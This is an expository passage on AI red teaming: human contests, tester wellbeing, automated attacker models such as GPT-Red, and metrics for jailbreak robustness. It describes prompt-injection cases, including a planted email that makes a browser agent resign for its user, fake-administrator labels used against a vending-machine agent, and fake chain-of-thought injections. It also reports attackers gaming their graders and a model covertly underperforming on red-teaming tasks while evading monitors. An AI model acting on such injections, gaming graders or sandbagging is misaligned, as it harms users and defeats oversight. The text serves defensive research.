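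Contests have since grown. Gray Swan's first, in autumn 2024, had 631 participants and about 100,000 attempts. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, Zou, Lin and colleagues collected 1.8 million attacks on 22 models in a month, and more than 60,000 succeeded. The prompt injection contest now recurs, with rounds through August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

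In November 2026, Gray Swan drew 4,508 people to a twelve-day event called Hazard Hunt. They sent 5.7 million messages and broke models 157,308 times, but only 1,179 people, about a quarter, succeeded even once. Money has helped attract people, with Gray Swan paying out more than $1 million since 2024. In October 2026, it announced a $300,000 challenge with leading labs. Gray Swan's *Latest News* describes the prize pool as its largest.

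A contest produces many working attacks, and the organisers have to decide who may see them. Dziemian and colleagues gave each lab the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, and gave the two government bodies all of the attacks. They published 95 attacks on Qwen that had failed against every closed model. Bounties for jailbreaks in live products use the same incentive, but the lab decides what to do with each report.

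### What people do better and worse than programs

People are still valuable for thinking of attacks that no existing test includes. For instance, testers got around the filters against sexual images in an early version of OpenAI's DALL-E with "visual synonyms", harmless things that look like the forbidden ones. The contest's simulation trick also came from one inventive person. For finding new attacks, the number of testers matters less than who they are, as Anthropic's crowd showed.

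Experts can also tell whether an answer is dangerous. Some of Anthropic's crowdworkers asked for instructions for making bombs or methamphetamine, and Ganguli and colleagues say that judging the answers takes knowledge of weapons or chemistry that the workers may not have had. Without it, a worker could flag a useless answer because it looks frightening, or overlook a dull one that contains the step an attacker was missing. Oathout and colleagues have cyber experts examine what a coding agent actually built for the same reason. Ahmad and colleagues expect judging to get harder because judges will need to know more as models improve.

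Human testers also bring language skills and local knowledge. A tester who knows a country's politics can recognise a slur or a false rumour that would look innocent in translation. For GPT-4o, OpenAI could use recordings from testers with many different voices and accents to check whether the model understood and refused equally well for all of them.

People can't produce nearly as many attacks as an attacking model such as GPT-Red. Contests partly make up for this, since Hazard Hunt's entrants sent more than 1,200 messages each on average, but the organisers can't direct all that effort to the areas that most need it. Repeating a manual test is even harder, because a year later the testers will have learned new tricks and some will have left. A lower success rate might then reflect a safer model or a weaker team. A lab can rerun the old attacks, but that doesn't measure what the same people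 would try against the new model.

Cost is the other limit. Anthropic paid its crowdworkers at least $60,000, or about $1.50 an attack. Ganguli and colleagues estimate that engineering and computing raised the total at least tenfold, which comes to at least $15 an attack. Specialists cost more per hour than crowdworkers, and security clearances or secure rooms would add to the cost.

### The strain on testers

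Red teamers spend their days getting models to produce disturbing material. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us* that this can be harder on them than content moderation is on moderators, because red teamers have to think like an abuser or an extremist to elicit the material, while moderators review what others have made. They cite reports of guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of post-traumatic stress among red teamers. Interviews for *AURA* (2024), a study of people who work with harmful content, found that the better someone was at breaking a model, the worse they could feel about themselves.

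People can feel guilty about what they typed to a machine. Pendse and colleagues point to a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a computer-generated woman. They showed physical signs of stress even though they knew she wasn't real. They showed less stress when they could only read her words, which weakens the comparison somewhat, since much red teaming happens in text.

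Anthropic found less distress when it surveyed the people who reviewed its crowd's attacks. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated themselves on average 0.31 for upset, 0.24 for ashamed and 1.73 for attentive, and several wrote that they enjoyed the work. But the survey collected only 49 responses from 15 people, who were reading attacks, not inventing them, and could preview each conversation and skip it. Their position is very different from that of a specialist who has to test for child abuse material every week. Neither the survey nor the interviews can show how common serious harm is.

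Anthropic took sensible, cheap precautions. It warned people in advance what they might see, let attackers choose their own topics, encouraged breaks and gave reviewers a shared chat channel with the research staff. Trust and safety professionals had advised paying for time because quotas add stress. Anthropic paid its reviewers by the hour but most of the attackers by the task, which probably also encouraged the template attacks. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) lists similar precautions and adds mood monitoring, and Ahmad and colleagues call for mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent.

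Pendse and colleagues also borrow ideas from other jobs. Actors who play disturbing characters have routines for stepping out of the role, and testers could do the same by keeping a separate computer profile for attacks and talking each session over with colleagues afterwards. Managers can rotate people between subjects and employ support staff who know the work, including former red teamers. Confidentiality makes all this harder, because testers often can't describe their work to friends or a wider professional community. Pendse and colleagues suggest that confidentiality agreements may cover the exploits but not how testers feel about the work, which would leave room for support groups across companies. Labs could make this explicit in the contract.

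Some testers in the *AURA* interviews worked from prepared lists of prompts, and one found it reassuring not to have come up with the prompts personally. But a person who only pastes in prepared prompts contributes no new ideas, and a program could do the pasting. Ahmad and colleagues hope automation will take over more of this work, so that people spend less time reading unpleasant material and more on the problems that need them.

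## Using AI models as attackers

In automated red teaming, a language model writes the attacks, sees how they fail and writes better ones. It works on a target, the model under test, while a grader decides whether the target has failed. The process is a loop:

1. The attacker receives a goal, such as getting an email assistant to forward a private message, and writes an attack.
2. The target reads the attack and replies or, if it is an agent, takes some action.
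3. The grader scores the result. It can be another language model or, for something as clear-cut as a deleted file, a simple program.
4. The attacker tries again with the earlier result in view, or a training program adjusts the attacker so that high-scoring attacks become more likely in future.

Retrying can improve a single attack, but it doesn't change the attacker model. Training makes the model more skilled at later attacks too. OpenAI's recent attacker models use both methods.

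In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) tested how much feedback from the target helps an attacking model. They gave an untrained attacker a fixed number of attempts at each test case. In one version it wrote every attack from scratch, and in the other it could see how the target had responded so far. The attacker succeeded in more cases with feedback, and the advantage grew with the number of attempts.

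### The first automated attackers

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind used one language model to write inputs that would make another produce harmful text. They wanted the inputs to be well-formed sentences. Some earlier methods used the target model's internal numbers to search for effective inputs, and could produce nonsense strings that no ordinary user would type. They also wanted the inputs to be varied, because many versions of one question would reveal only one fault.

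The attacker model could also hold whole conversations. These showed that one offensive reply tends to lead to more, so a chatbot should end such an exchange early. DeepMind presented the method as one component among many, which is still a fair description.

One version of the attacker was trained with reinforcement learning, using a classifier for toxic text as the grader. Much of the later research tries to fix a problem with this approach.

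### Why a trained attacker repeats itself

An attacker that earns reward only for success has no reason to try anything new once it has found something that works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it knows one trick that works 95% of the time and another that works 90% of the time. If it uses the better trick for a share q of its attacks, then

average reward = 0.95q + 0.90(1 − q) = 0.90 + 0.05q.

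An attacker model that can choose between two tricks earns the highest reward by always using the better one, so training pushes it to do that. Researchers call this mode collapse. The other trick may expose a separate weakness that is nearly as serious, but the developer won't learn about it from this attacker.

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tested attacker models on GPT-4 Turbo. An attacker trained only for success got a harmful answer with 96% of its attacks, but the attacks were almost identical. A model that was asked for attacks without being trained to produce them wrote varied ones, but only about 1% worked. Neither set is much use for fixing the target, because training on the first would teach it to resist only one trick and the second contains very few attacks that work.

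### Rewarding variety

Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI first generated a large and varied list of goals, then trained an attacker to achieve whichever goal it was given.

The attacker's goals are easy to produce because they don't have to work as attacks. For prompt injection, Beutel and colleagues showed a language model a few examples and asked for 200 more. For jailbreaks, they had a model turn each of a set of existing attacks by human testers into a specific goal, such as "explain how to embezzle money." A broader goal like "explain how to commit a crime" would let the attacker choose the easiest crime every time.

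Each goal has its own yes-or-no question for the grader, such as whether the text urges daily exercise. The reward for success is the probability the grader assigns to "yes". Prompt injection needs separate questions because no single question would work for every goal. Advice to exercise is a good answer for a user who asked about fitness, but it suggests a successful injection if the user asked about train times.

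The attacker then makes several attempts at the same goal, five during training. After each attempt, it receives feedback on whether the attack worked and whether it was too similar to earlier ones, and then has to write a different one. Beutel and colleagues measured similarity with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

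Plain embeddings mostly capture the subject of an attack, though, and two attacks can use the same trick on different subjects. Asking for a satirical newspaper column about robbery and another about running people over is one trick, used twice. Beutel and colleagues therefore removed the part of each embedding that described the goal and compared what was left, which they called the style. If s(p) is the style of attack p, the reward for novelty in the latest attempt T is

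R_new = 1 − the highest value of sim(s(p_T), s(p_t)) over all earlier attempts t.

An attacker could score well on this by padding its attacks with random text, so there is also a penalty for length. Another term keeps the first attempt fairly close to a sample attack supplied with the goal. The samples mostly don't work, but they are varied, and staying near them stops the attacker from opening with the same trick each time. The full reward is

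R = R_success × R_example × R_new × R_length.

R_example applies only to the first attempt, and R_new only to later ones. Suppose the goal is to make an assistant add an unwanted link to its answer. The scores below are invented and omit some rescaling that Beutel and colleagues apply to the novelty term.

| Attempt | R_success | R_example | R_new | R_length | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A polite request hidden in a web page | 0.80 | 0.90 | – | 1.00 | 0.72 |
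| 2. The same request with a few words changed | 0.80 | – | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| 3. A different approach that works less often | 0.60 | – | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| 4. An original text that the assistant ignores | 0.02 | – | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

The attacker earns the highest reward by finding a second approach, even a less reliable one. Multiplying the terms makes the other options unattractive. If the reward were the average of the terms that apply, the failed attempt 4 would score 0.64 and the useful attempt 3 only 0.73, so the attacker could do nearly as well by writing original nonsense.

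The remedy made the attacks more varied but somewhat less successful. Beutel and colleagues trained each kind of attacker three times and tested it on jailbreak goals that weren't in its training data. In the results, a higher variety or style score means the attacks differed more.

| Attacker | Success rate | Variety | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, without training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
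| Trained only for success | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Trained with goals and sample attacks | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| The same, with several attempts and a reward for novelty | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| The same, with novelty judged by style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

Results varied considerably between training runs, and a moderation classifier judged success in this table. When Beutel and colleagues instead measured whether the attacker had achieved its assigned goal, the rate was 15% for the attacker trained with goals and sample attacks, and 3% for those that made several attempts. The rates were low because R_success for jailbreaks averaged the score on the goal's own question with the moderation score, so an attacker could earn half the reward by eliciting anything offensive, and mostly did so while ignoring the goal.

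The prompt injection tests didn't have this problem because the goal's own question was the only measure of success. The untrained attacker succeeded 2% of the time, and the trained ones between 32% and 42%. These figures are less impressive than those for jailbreaks, but they are better evidence that the method works.

### The attacker for the Atlas browser

Beutel and colleagues could tell whether an injection had worked by reading a single answer. By late 2025, OpenAI also had to protect the agent in ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser where the model can click, type and send email for the user. An attack on that agent may succeed only after a long series of actions.

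OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company used reinforcement learning to train a language model to find prompt injections against the Atlas browser agent. Before committing to an attack, the attacker model can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the agent as if it had come across the draft and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker revises the draft and repeats this several times. The record is much more useful than a pass or fail result because it shows the step at which the agent began to treat the draft as suspicious.

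OpenAI's attacker model found one attack in which a planted email told the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, followed its instructions, and resigned on the user's behalf. Other attacks led the agent through tens or even hundreds of steps, and some used strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red teaming or in outside reports.

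OpenAI's attacker has an advantage over real criminals because it can see the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show to outsiders. This helps the company find weaknesses first, but criminals might not have been able to find some of the same attacks. After the attacker found a new class of injection, OpenAI trained a new version of the agent to resist it, strengthened the safeguards around the agent and sent the update to all Atlas users. It published no attack success rates from before or after the update, so outsiders can't judge how much safer the browser became.

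### Training attackers and defenders together

OpenAI trained GPT-Red, an attacking model it announced in July 2026, at the same time as a group of defending models, a method called self-play. This avoided a problem with training the two sides in turn, where the attacker gets very good at beating a target that the lab is about to replace, and the new target has practised only on old attacks.

Each training exercise starts with an ordinary task, such as answering a question from search results or fixing some code. Wallace and colleagues adapted most of these from tasks that OpenAI already used to train its models' abilities, so they didn't have to invent thousands of scenarios. The training system picks a defender and a place where an outsider could plausibly plant something, such as the body of an email or a banner on a web page. It also gives GPT-Red a goal, such as making the defender upload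 private data or delete a folder. GPT-Red practises against the defender and submits a final attack. The system then inserts the attack and lets the defender carry on with its task.

GPT-Red receives a reward if the attack achieves its goal within the rules. The defender receives one if it both resists the attack and completes the user's task. If it were rewarded only for resisting attacks, it could learn to refuse to open email at all.

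For jailbreaks, the grader measures how close the defender's answer is to the most harmful answer possible. GPT-Red tries to raise that score, and the defender tries to lower it.

The rules keep the exercise realistic. GPT-Red can change one tool result or a few unimportant files, but not the user's instructions to the agent. It sees the user's latest message and the text it is about to replace, and it can query the defender a limited number of times. An attack that breaks the rules earns no reward, even if it works. Unlike a real attacker, though, GPT-Red can sometimes read the defender's full record and often sees the probability the defender assigned to each word.

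In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often collapsed into a narrow set of tricks, much as Beutel's did when trained only for success. Wallace and colleagues solved this by adding more defenders with different strengths. A trick that beats one defender may fail against the next, so the attacker gets more reward by probing each one for its weakness. In one test, they trained an early version of the attacker against nine defenders, then tried the attacks meant for each defender on the other eight. Many of these attacks failed, which suggests the attacker had adapted to each defender.

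Smaller experiments also showed how the contest between attacker and defender developed. The attacker's success rate rose when it found a new approach, fell when the defender learned to resist it, and rose again when the attacker found another. Early attacks were crude attempts to override the system's instructions. Later ones were more elaborate and included what OpenAI calls fake chain-of-thought, in which the planted text imitates the defender's private reasoning and the defender continues from it as if the thoughts were its own.

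Later versions of the attacker were almost always better than earlier ones at breaking every version of the defender, which suggests that the attacker mostly didn't forget old tricks as it learned new ones. Defenders also became more robust, and did so faster, when they trained against an attacker that was learning too than when they trained against a fixed one. That comparison covered only direct prompt injection on a small model, but it is the best evidence for self-play itself because the other conditions were the same.

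Keeping an attacker model and a defender model in balance is difficult because training has to improve several properties of both at once, as Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning to Attack and Defend*. For instance, the attacker has to be varied and realistic as well as successful, and the defender has to remain helpful.

OpenAI started GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and trained it with about as much computing power as it used for the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 production model. Wallace and colleagues call this the largest documented safety training run. Few organisations outside the frontier labs could repeat it, and OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use so that criminals can't get it.

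### GPT-Red against people and real systems

To compare GPT-Red with human testers, OpenAI rebuilt the scenarios from the prompt injection contest that Gray Swan had run with the UK AI Security Institute. GPT-Red had not been trained on any of them. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the paper, GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers.

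Part of the gap between GPT-Red's 84% and the people's 13% comes from testing drafts on the target. Ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people when it wrote a single attack for each scenario, and much better once it could test its drafts. GPT-Red did better still under those conditions, so its training clearly helped, but by less than the full gap suggests. The scenarios also fixed the goal and the place for the attack in advance. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find kinds of attack, or whole situations, that GPT-Red would not consider.

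OpenAI's office has a vending machine run by an AI agent that another company, Andon Labs, built. The agent talks to customers on Slack, sets prices and orders stock. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of the system, a simulation to practise on and three goals. GPT-Red then attacked the real machine, where the stakes were low, and achieved all three. It cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, got the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. The attack used false labels that made the message appear to come from a trusted administrator.

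Wallace and colleagues also compared GPT-Red with GPT-5.5 on ten tasks that involved stealing data from a coding agent, giving both models the same tools. They progressed at a similar rate on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then got stuck while GPT-Red went on to solve harder ones. A lab that needs to find only the obvious weaknesses may therefore do well with an ordinary model that has access to the target, which costs far less than training a specialist.

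### The effect on OpenAI's models

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and earlier versions of GPT-Red supplied attacks for previous models. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct prompt injection, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as the company's best production model from four months earlier. It failed against 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. Fake chain-of-thought attacks worked about 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and about 4% of the time on GPT-5.6.

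These models differ in more than their exposure to GPT-Red, so its attacks may not account for all of the improvement. OpenAI did rule out the possibility that the model had become safer by doing less. It reports that general abilities were unaffected and that it also checked for unnecessary refusals.

OpenAI reports that resistance to indirect injection rose again with its next model, from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for GPT-6 Astra. The share of attempts that succeeded therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, or to about one-eighteenth. Astra's resistance to direct injection reached 99.99%, so that test can no longer distinguish between good models.

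All of these figures come from attackers that OpenAI built, mostly from the same family that helped train the models. The drop was smaller on attacks from Gray Swan's contests, where the estimated success rate with 15 attempts per scenario fell from 27.0% to 8.5%. The two measures aren't directly comparable, since an attacker with more attempts succeeds more often, but a buyer who wants to know how well Astra would resist outside attackers should give more weight to Gray Swan's.

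### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind's 2025 paper *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes automated attackers that repeatedly rewrote an injection to get Gemini to leak a user's private information. Google trained later versions of Gemini on attacks of this kind. Google also found that a defence can look strong against a fixed set of attacks but fail once the attacker adapts to it. Wallace and colleagues group this paper with other earlier work in which the attacker either had no special training or was trained on narrow goals in a few settings.

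Wallace and colleagues cite Anthropic's safety report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example of a common approach. A developer collects attacks from human testers, from models prompted to attack and from real traffic, and rewards its model for resisting them. Wallace and colleagues argue that these collections are too small, so the model learns to resist the attacks they contain but remains vulnerable to others.

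That is a competitor's assessment, and the contest results complicate it. Claude Opus 4.5 was the hardest model to break in the human contest that OpenAI later used to test GPT-Red, so self-play on GPT-Red's scale evidently isn't the only way to make a model robust.

### What automated attackers get wrong

An attacker learns to satisfy its grader, which it can sometimes do without finding a fault in the target. Wallace and colleagues give an example in which the target's instructions forbid emojis and symbols, and a program checks for them. The attacker asks for a reply in Chinese, and the target reasonably complies. The program wrongly flags the Chinese characters as forbidden symbols, so the attacker is rewarded. The researchers say their attackers commonly exploit ambiguous cases like this.

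Another trick is to put the harmful text into the prompt and ask only for a translation. The answer looks dangerous but gives the attacker no new information. OpenAI rejects such attacks, along with any that don't look like plausible conversations. These rules only close loopholes that someone has noticed, and Beutel and colleagues describe the general problem as unsolved. Asking the grader narrower questions seemed to help, though their evidence for this was anecdotal. The practical precaution is to have people read a sample of the attacks graded as successful before trusting the total or training a model on them. Otherwise, a target trained against a faulty grader could learn, for example, to avoid replying in Chinese.

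Automated attackers also miss harms that nobody has specified. GPT-Red looks for attacks that steal data, run untrusted code or delete files because people wrote those goals. Human testers noticed GPT-4o's odd tendency to imitate the user's voice. An automated attacker trying to steal a password could have triggered the same behaviour many times, and every attempt would have counted as a failure. Generating goals with a language model widens the search, but the model starts from examples that people have chosen.

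A third problem is that the test attacks can be too similar to those used in training. To address this, Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and saved the stronger half for testing. They also kept one dataset from each area, and the whole area of agentic coding, out of training. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests, and 89% in the best case. It therefore failed at least 11% of the time on these difficult, unfamiliar attacks, compared with 0.05% on GPT-Red's direct injections. Some of those failures are grading errors, but the range shows how much a robustness score depends on which attacks are in the test.

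Attacks written by people are not always a tougher test. GPT-5.6 resisted every attack in the contest's dataset, according to results in which a person had corrected one grading mistake. But the contestants had written those attacks for older models and could not adapt them to GPT-5.6. When OpenAI tested Astra for release, it also used attackers that had played no part in training.

### Attackers that hold back

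These methods assume that the attacker model is trying to succeed. Some models openly refuse to attack, a problem Beutel and colleagues addressed by starting from a model without safety training. A model that quietly does a poor job is much harder to deal with. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra underperformed on some safety research tasks, including red teaming, and that the company's monitors mostly missed this (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*).

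The finding weakens the evidence from failed attacks in particular, because an AI attacker that made little effort can get the same score as one that tried hard against a robust target. A successful attack is still good evidence, since anyone can rerun it. Reading the attacker's reasoning may not show why an attack failed. OpenAI had already reported in September that, when testers told it to, Astra could underperform on evaluations without being detected.

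A lab can check an attacker by giving it targets with known weaknesses. If an attacker that usually finds nine out of ten suddenly finds three, something is wrong with it. However, a model that recognises a planted weakness could perform well on the check and still hold back on the real job. Running several attackers from different developers would also help, as they are less likely to hold back on the same tasks.

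An attacker trained for the job, like GPT-Red, should be less prone to holding back than a general-purpose model merely asked to attack. Holding back lowers its reward, so training tends to remove the habit. But reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that occurs at least occasionally, so it can't reinforce the attacker's best attacks if the attacker never tries them.

### Dividing the work between people and programs

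OpenAI says in *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* that it uses manual, automated and mixed methods. Mixed methods combine people's ideas and judgement with a program's speed and consistency.

Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-Red readily follows a few examples or general advice about strategy. A human tester who finds a promising trick can therefore give it to GPT-Red to find out where else it applies. OpenAI can do the same with techniques it sees criminals using against Atlas.

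The best use of human testers also depends on gaps in the program's training. GPT-Red was trained less on image-based attacks, long conversations and jailbreaks than on text-based prompt injection. Until OpenAI fills these gaps, as it plans to, specialists' time is probably better spent on long conversations about dangerous subjects than on more malicious emails.

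## Turning attacks into numbers

Whether people or programs write the attacks, the lab has to reduce thousands of transcripts to a few numbers. The most common is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that get the forbidden result. This rate means little without the attack budget, which is how many attempts, hours or dollars the attacker could use.

### Success per attempt and within a budget

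Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of failing k times in a row is (1 − p)^k, so

chance of at least one success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. A success rate that looks negligible per attempt can therefore be alarming in a product that lets people retry many times.

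Gray Swan's success rates, based on 1,810 curated prompt injections with 15 attempts allowed per scenario, were 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent and every behaviour (each harmful action the attacker wants) were equally easy to trigger, the success rate per attempt would be about 0.6% for Astra and 2.1% for Sol. But OpenAI notes that the published figures are averages across behaviours, and very different patterns of failure can produce the same average. The patterns below are invented, and all match Astra's 8.5%.

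| Pattern of failure | Within 1 attempt | Within 15 | Within 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on every behaviour work 0.6% of the time | 0.6% | 8.5% | 45% |
| Attacks on one behaviour in ten work 12% of the time, and the rest never work | 1.2% | 8.5% | 10% |
| Attacks on 8.5% of behaviours always work, and the rest never work | 8.5% | 8.5% | 8.5% |

If a model's defences are slightly weak against every harmful behaviour, a persistent attacker can eventually elicit almost any of them, and the developer has to make the whole model more robust. If the defences always fail for a few behaviours and hold for the rest, repeated attempts don't help the attacker, but anyone can elicit those few on the first try, so the developer should fix them first. OpenAI's chart also shows the attack success rates for 1 and 10 attempts, and how steeply they rise helps to distinguish these cases. A separate rate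 for each behaviour would show which case applies.

Gray Swan's tracker gives the chance that a single attempt breaks a model. Its November 2026 figures for the newest models cover jailbreaks aimed at getting help with chemical or biological weapons. The last column of the table below applies the formula to the biological rates.

| Model | Chemical, one attempt | Biological, one attempt | Biological, within 15 attempts, at most |
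|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 36% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 40% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 62% |

The formula gives a maximum here because any concentration of successful attacks in a few requests would lower the success rate within 15 attempts. An attacker who learns from each failed attempt could still exceed that maximum.

In Hazard Hunt, break rates per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, but Gray Swan counted every message from a contestant as an attempt. By that count, a contestant who always breaks a model on the tenth message has a 10% success rate, even though every conversation ends in a break.

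### What a fruitless search supports

Suppose that testers spend 1,000 hours on a model and find no universal jailbreak. If discoveries come at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the chance of finding none in T hours is e^(−λT). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a fruitless search would still happen 5% of the time:

e^(−1,000λ) = 0.05, so λ ≈ 3/1,000 per hour.

The upper bound is one discovery per 333 hours. It comes from the statistical rule of three, which puts the upper bound at about 3/n after n trials without a success. The search is therefore good evidence against a rate much higher than the upper bound for similar effort, but it is not evidence that universal jailbreaks don't exist. If 10,000 people each attack the product for an hour after launch, they would make about 30 discoveries at the upper bound and about three at a tenth of that rate.

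The assumption of a constant rate is weak, though. Testers tend to try their best ideas first, which lowers the rate over time, but they also learn how the safeguards react, which raises it. Twenty people who know the same tricks try fewer kinds of attack in 1,000 hours than twenty who know different ones. The rate can also rise suddenly when somebody publishes a new technique.

Skill matters too, and FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* gives an idea of how much. Its researchers combined known jailbreak techniques at random and tried 1,000 combinations on each model. Against Grok 4.5, 63 of them were universal. An experienced red teamer then built 500 combinations from the same techniques, and 385 were universal, about 12 times the random rate. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 of the 1,000 random combinations were universal, compared with 231 of the red teamer's 500, about 26 times the random rate.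 Testers who do no better than random search would therefore greatly underestimate what a skilled outsider could find in the same time. A lab that reports an unsuccessful search should state who searched, what access they had and whether they were still making partial progress when they stopped.

### Effort in hours

When testers find a jailbreak, the time it took them measures the safeguard's strength. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get a universal jailbreak for biological misuse working on the older model and more than seven hours on the newer one, about 40 times as long. The attacks were similarly effective, getting answers to 98% and 89% of requests.

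The expert broke the older model with an attack that was already public, but had to invent one for the newer model. So ten minutes is roughly the time it takes to apply a known attack, and is little guide to how long a new one would have taken. Closing off known attacks is still progress, since most attackers can't invent their own.

The institute found similar gaps elsewhere. On one model, finding a universal jailbreak took about five hours for biological requests and ten minutes for other harmful requests. For biological misuse, it took 30 minutes on one provider's recent model and five hours on another's. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's testing, Davies uses the difference between categories to explain why system cards and social media posts seem to contradict each other. A card can correctly report strong biological safeguards while users post toxic answers from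 the same model.

Davies calls time to jailbreak "a pretty rough metric", and a simple calculation supports this. Suppose two models are equally strong, discoveries come at a constant rate, and an expert searches each model once. By luck alone, the second search will take at least ten times as long as the first about one time in 11, and at least forty times as long about one time in 41. The tenfold difference between providers is therefore suggestive at best if each figure comes from a single search. Having several experts work separately on each model would give a much better estimate, but their time is expensive.

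Times also go out of date when attackers or defenders improve. In 2026 the institute developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. It worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step agent tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version, so the six-hour figure applies to the earlier one.

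Computing time is also hard to interpret. OpenAI reports 200,000 GPU-hours for one part of its automated attacks on Astra. That figure includes only the computing that Astra used. A more efficient attacker would have tested more in the same number of GPU-hours.

### Effort in dollars

FAR.AI's leaderboard, published in July 2026, measures robustness by what an attacker would have to pay. The researchers collected 67 techniques, such as role-play, encodings and false claims of authority, and combined them into attacks. Running every attack on every harmful request would have cost too much, so they used a series of filters:

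1. Try each attack on 8 requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks, and keep it if it works on at least half.
2. Try the survivors on 24 new requests and again keep those that work on at least half.
3. Run the rest on all 72 requests in the domain. An attack that works on at least 75% counts as universal.

A universal jailbreak cost an average of $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of the 1,500 attacks worked on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

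The cost depends on the price of an attempt, the number of attempts needed to judge each attack, and the number of attacks the attacker has to go through. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attempt costs 20 cents, one attack in 20 is universal, and one in 10 passes a first check on 8 requests. FAR.AI calculates that the attacker needs 103 attempts in total to be reasonably sure an attack is universal. The expected cost is then

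$0.20 × (8 + 0.1 × 95) × 20 = $70.

An attacker who skips the first check pays for all 103 attempts every time, or $412. The safeguards are identical in both cases.

FAR.AI's own figures vary just as much. For Grok 4.5's cyber safeguards, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives a cost of $24 per jailbreak, averaged over all the jailbreaks found. The technical report estimates $206 for an attacker who needs only one jailbreak and runs a cheap check on attacks before confirming the promising ones. Without the cheap check, the estimate rises to $954. The models rank in the same order whichever method FAR.AI uses, so the ranking deserves more trust than any of the cost estimates. The estimates also depend on the price of the model's API, because halving it would halve the cost of a jailbreak without weakening the safeguards.

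When FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for a model in a given domain, it used the rule of three to estimate that finding one would cost at least $14,200, if one exists. Every such combination of model and domain got the same bound, including Grok 4.5 on biology, so the bound reflects how hard FAR.AI searched more than how strong the safeguards are. The bound also applies to the average cost, so an attacker could succeed for less. If the true average were $14,200, an attacker would have about a 10% chance of success after spending $1,420.

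A clean result depends on which attacks were tried. GPT-5.5 also withstood every attack in FAR.AI's test, although the UK institute needed only six hours to break its cyber safeguards. OpenAI's later updates may explain some of the difference. But FAR.AI left out attacks that adjust to the model's replies, because they would have cost too much to run at this scale, while the institute's experts could adjust theirs. FAR.AI presents the leaderboard as a minimum standard and warns that passing it doesn't certify a model as secure.

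### Errors by the grader

All these figures depend on someone or something deciding which attacks worked. FAR.AI checked its automated grader against human labels for 600 responses. The grader missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attacks. If t is the true success rate, m the share of real successes that a grader misses and f the share of failures that it wrongly flags, then

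measured rate = t × (1 − m) + (1 − t) × f.

With FAR.AI's error rates, the grader would report a true attack success rate of 50% as 39%, and a true rate of 1% as 3%. It therefore makes weak models look better than they are and strong models look worse. At the true rate of 1%, three out of four reported successes would be false.

The misses matter most for attacks near a threshold. If the misses were spread evenly, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach a measured rate of 75%, the threshold for a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI acknowledges that it may have missed some jailbreaks, and this gap suggests the number could be quite large. It still found hundreds in the two weaker models, so the main conclusion doesn't change.

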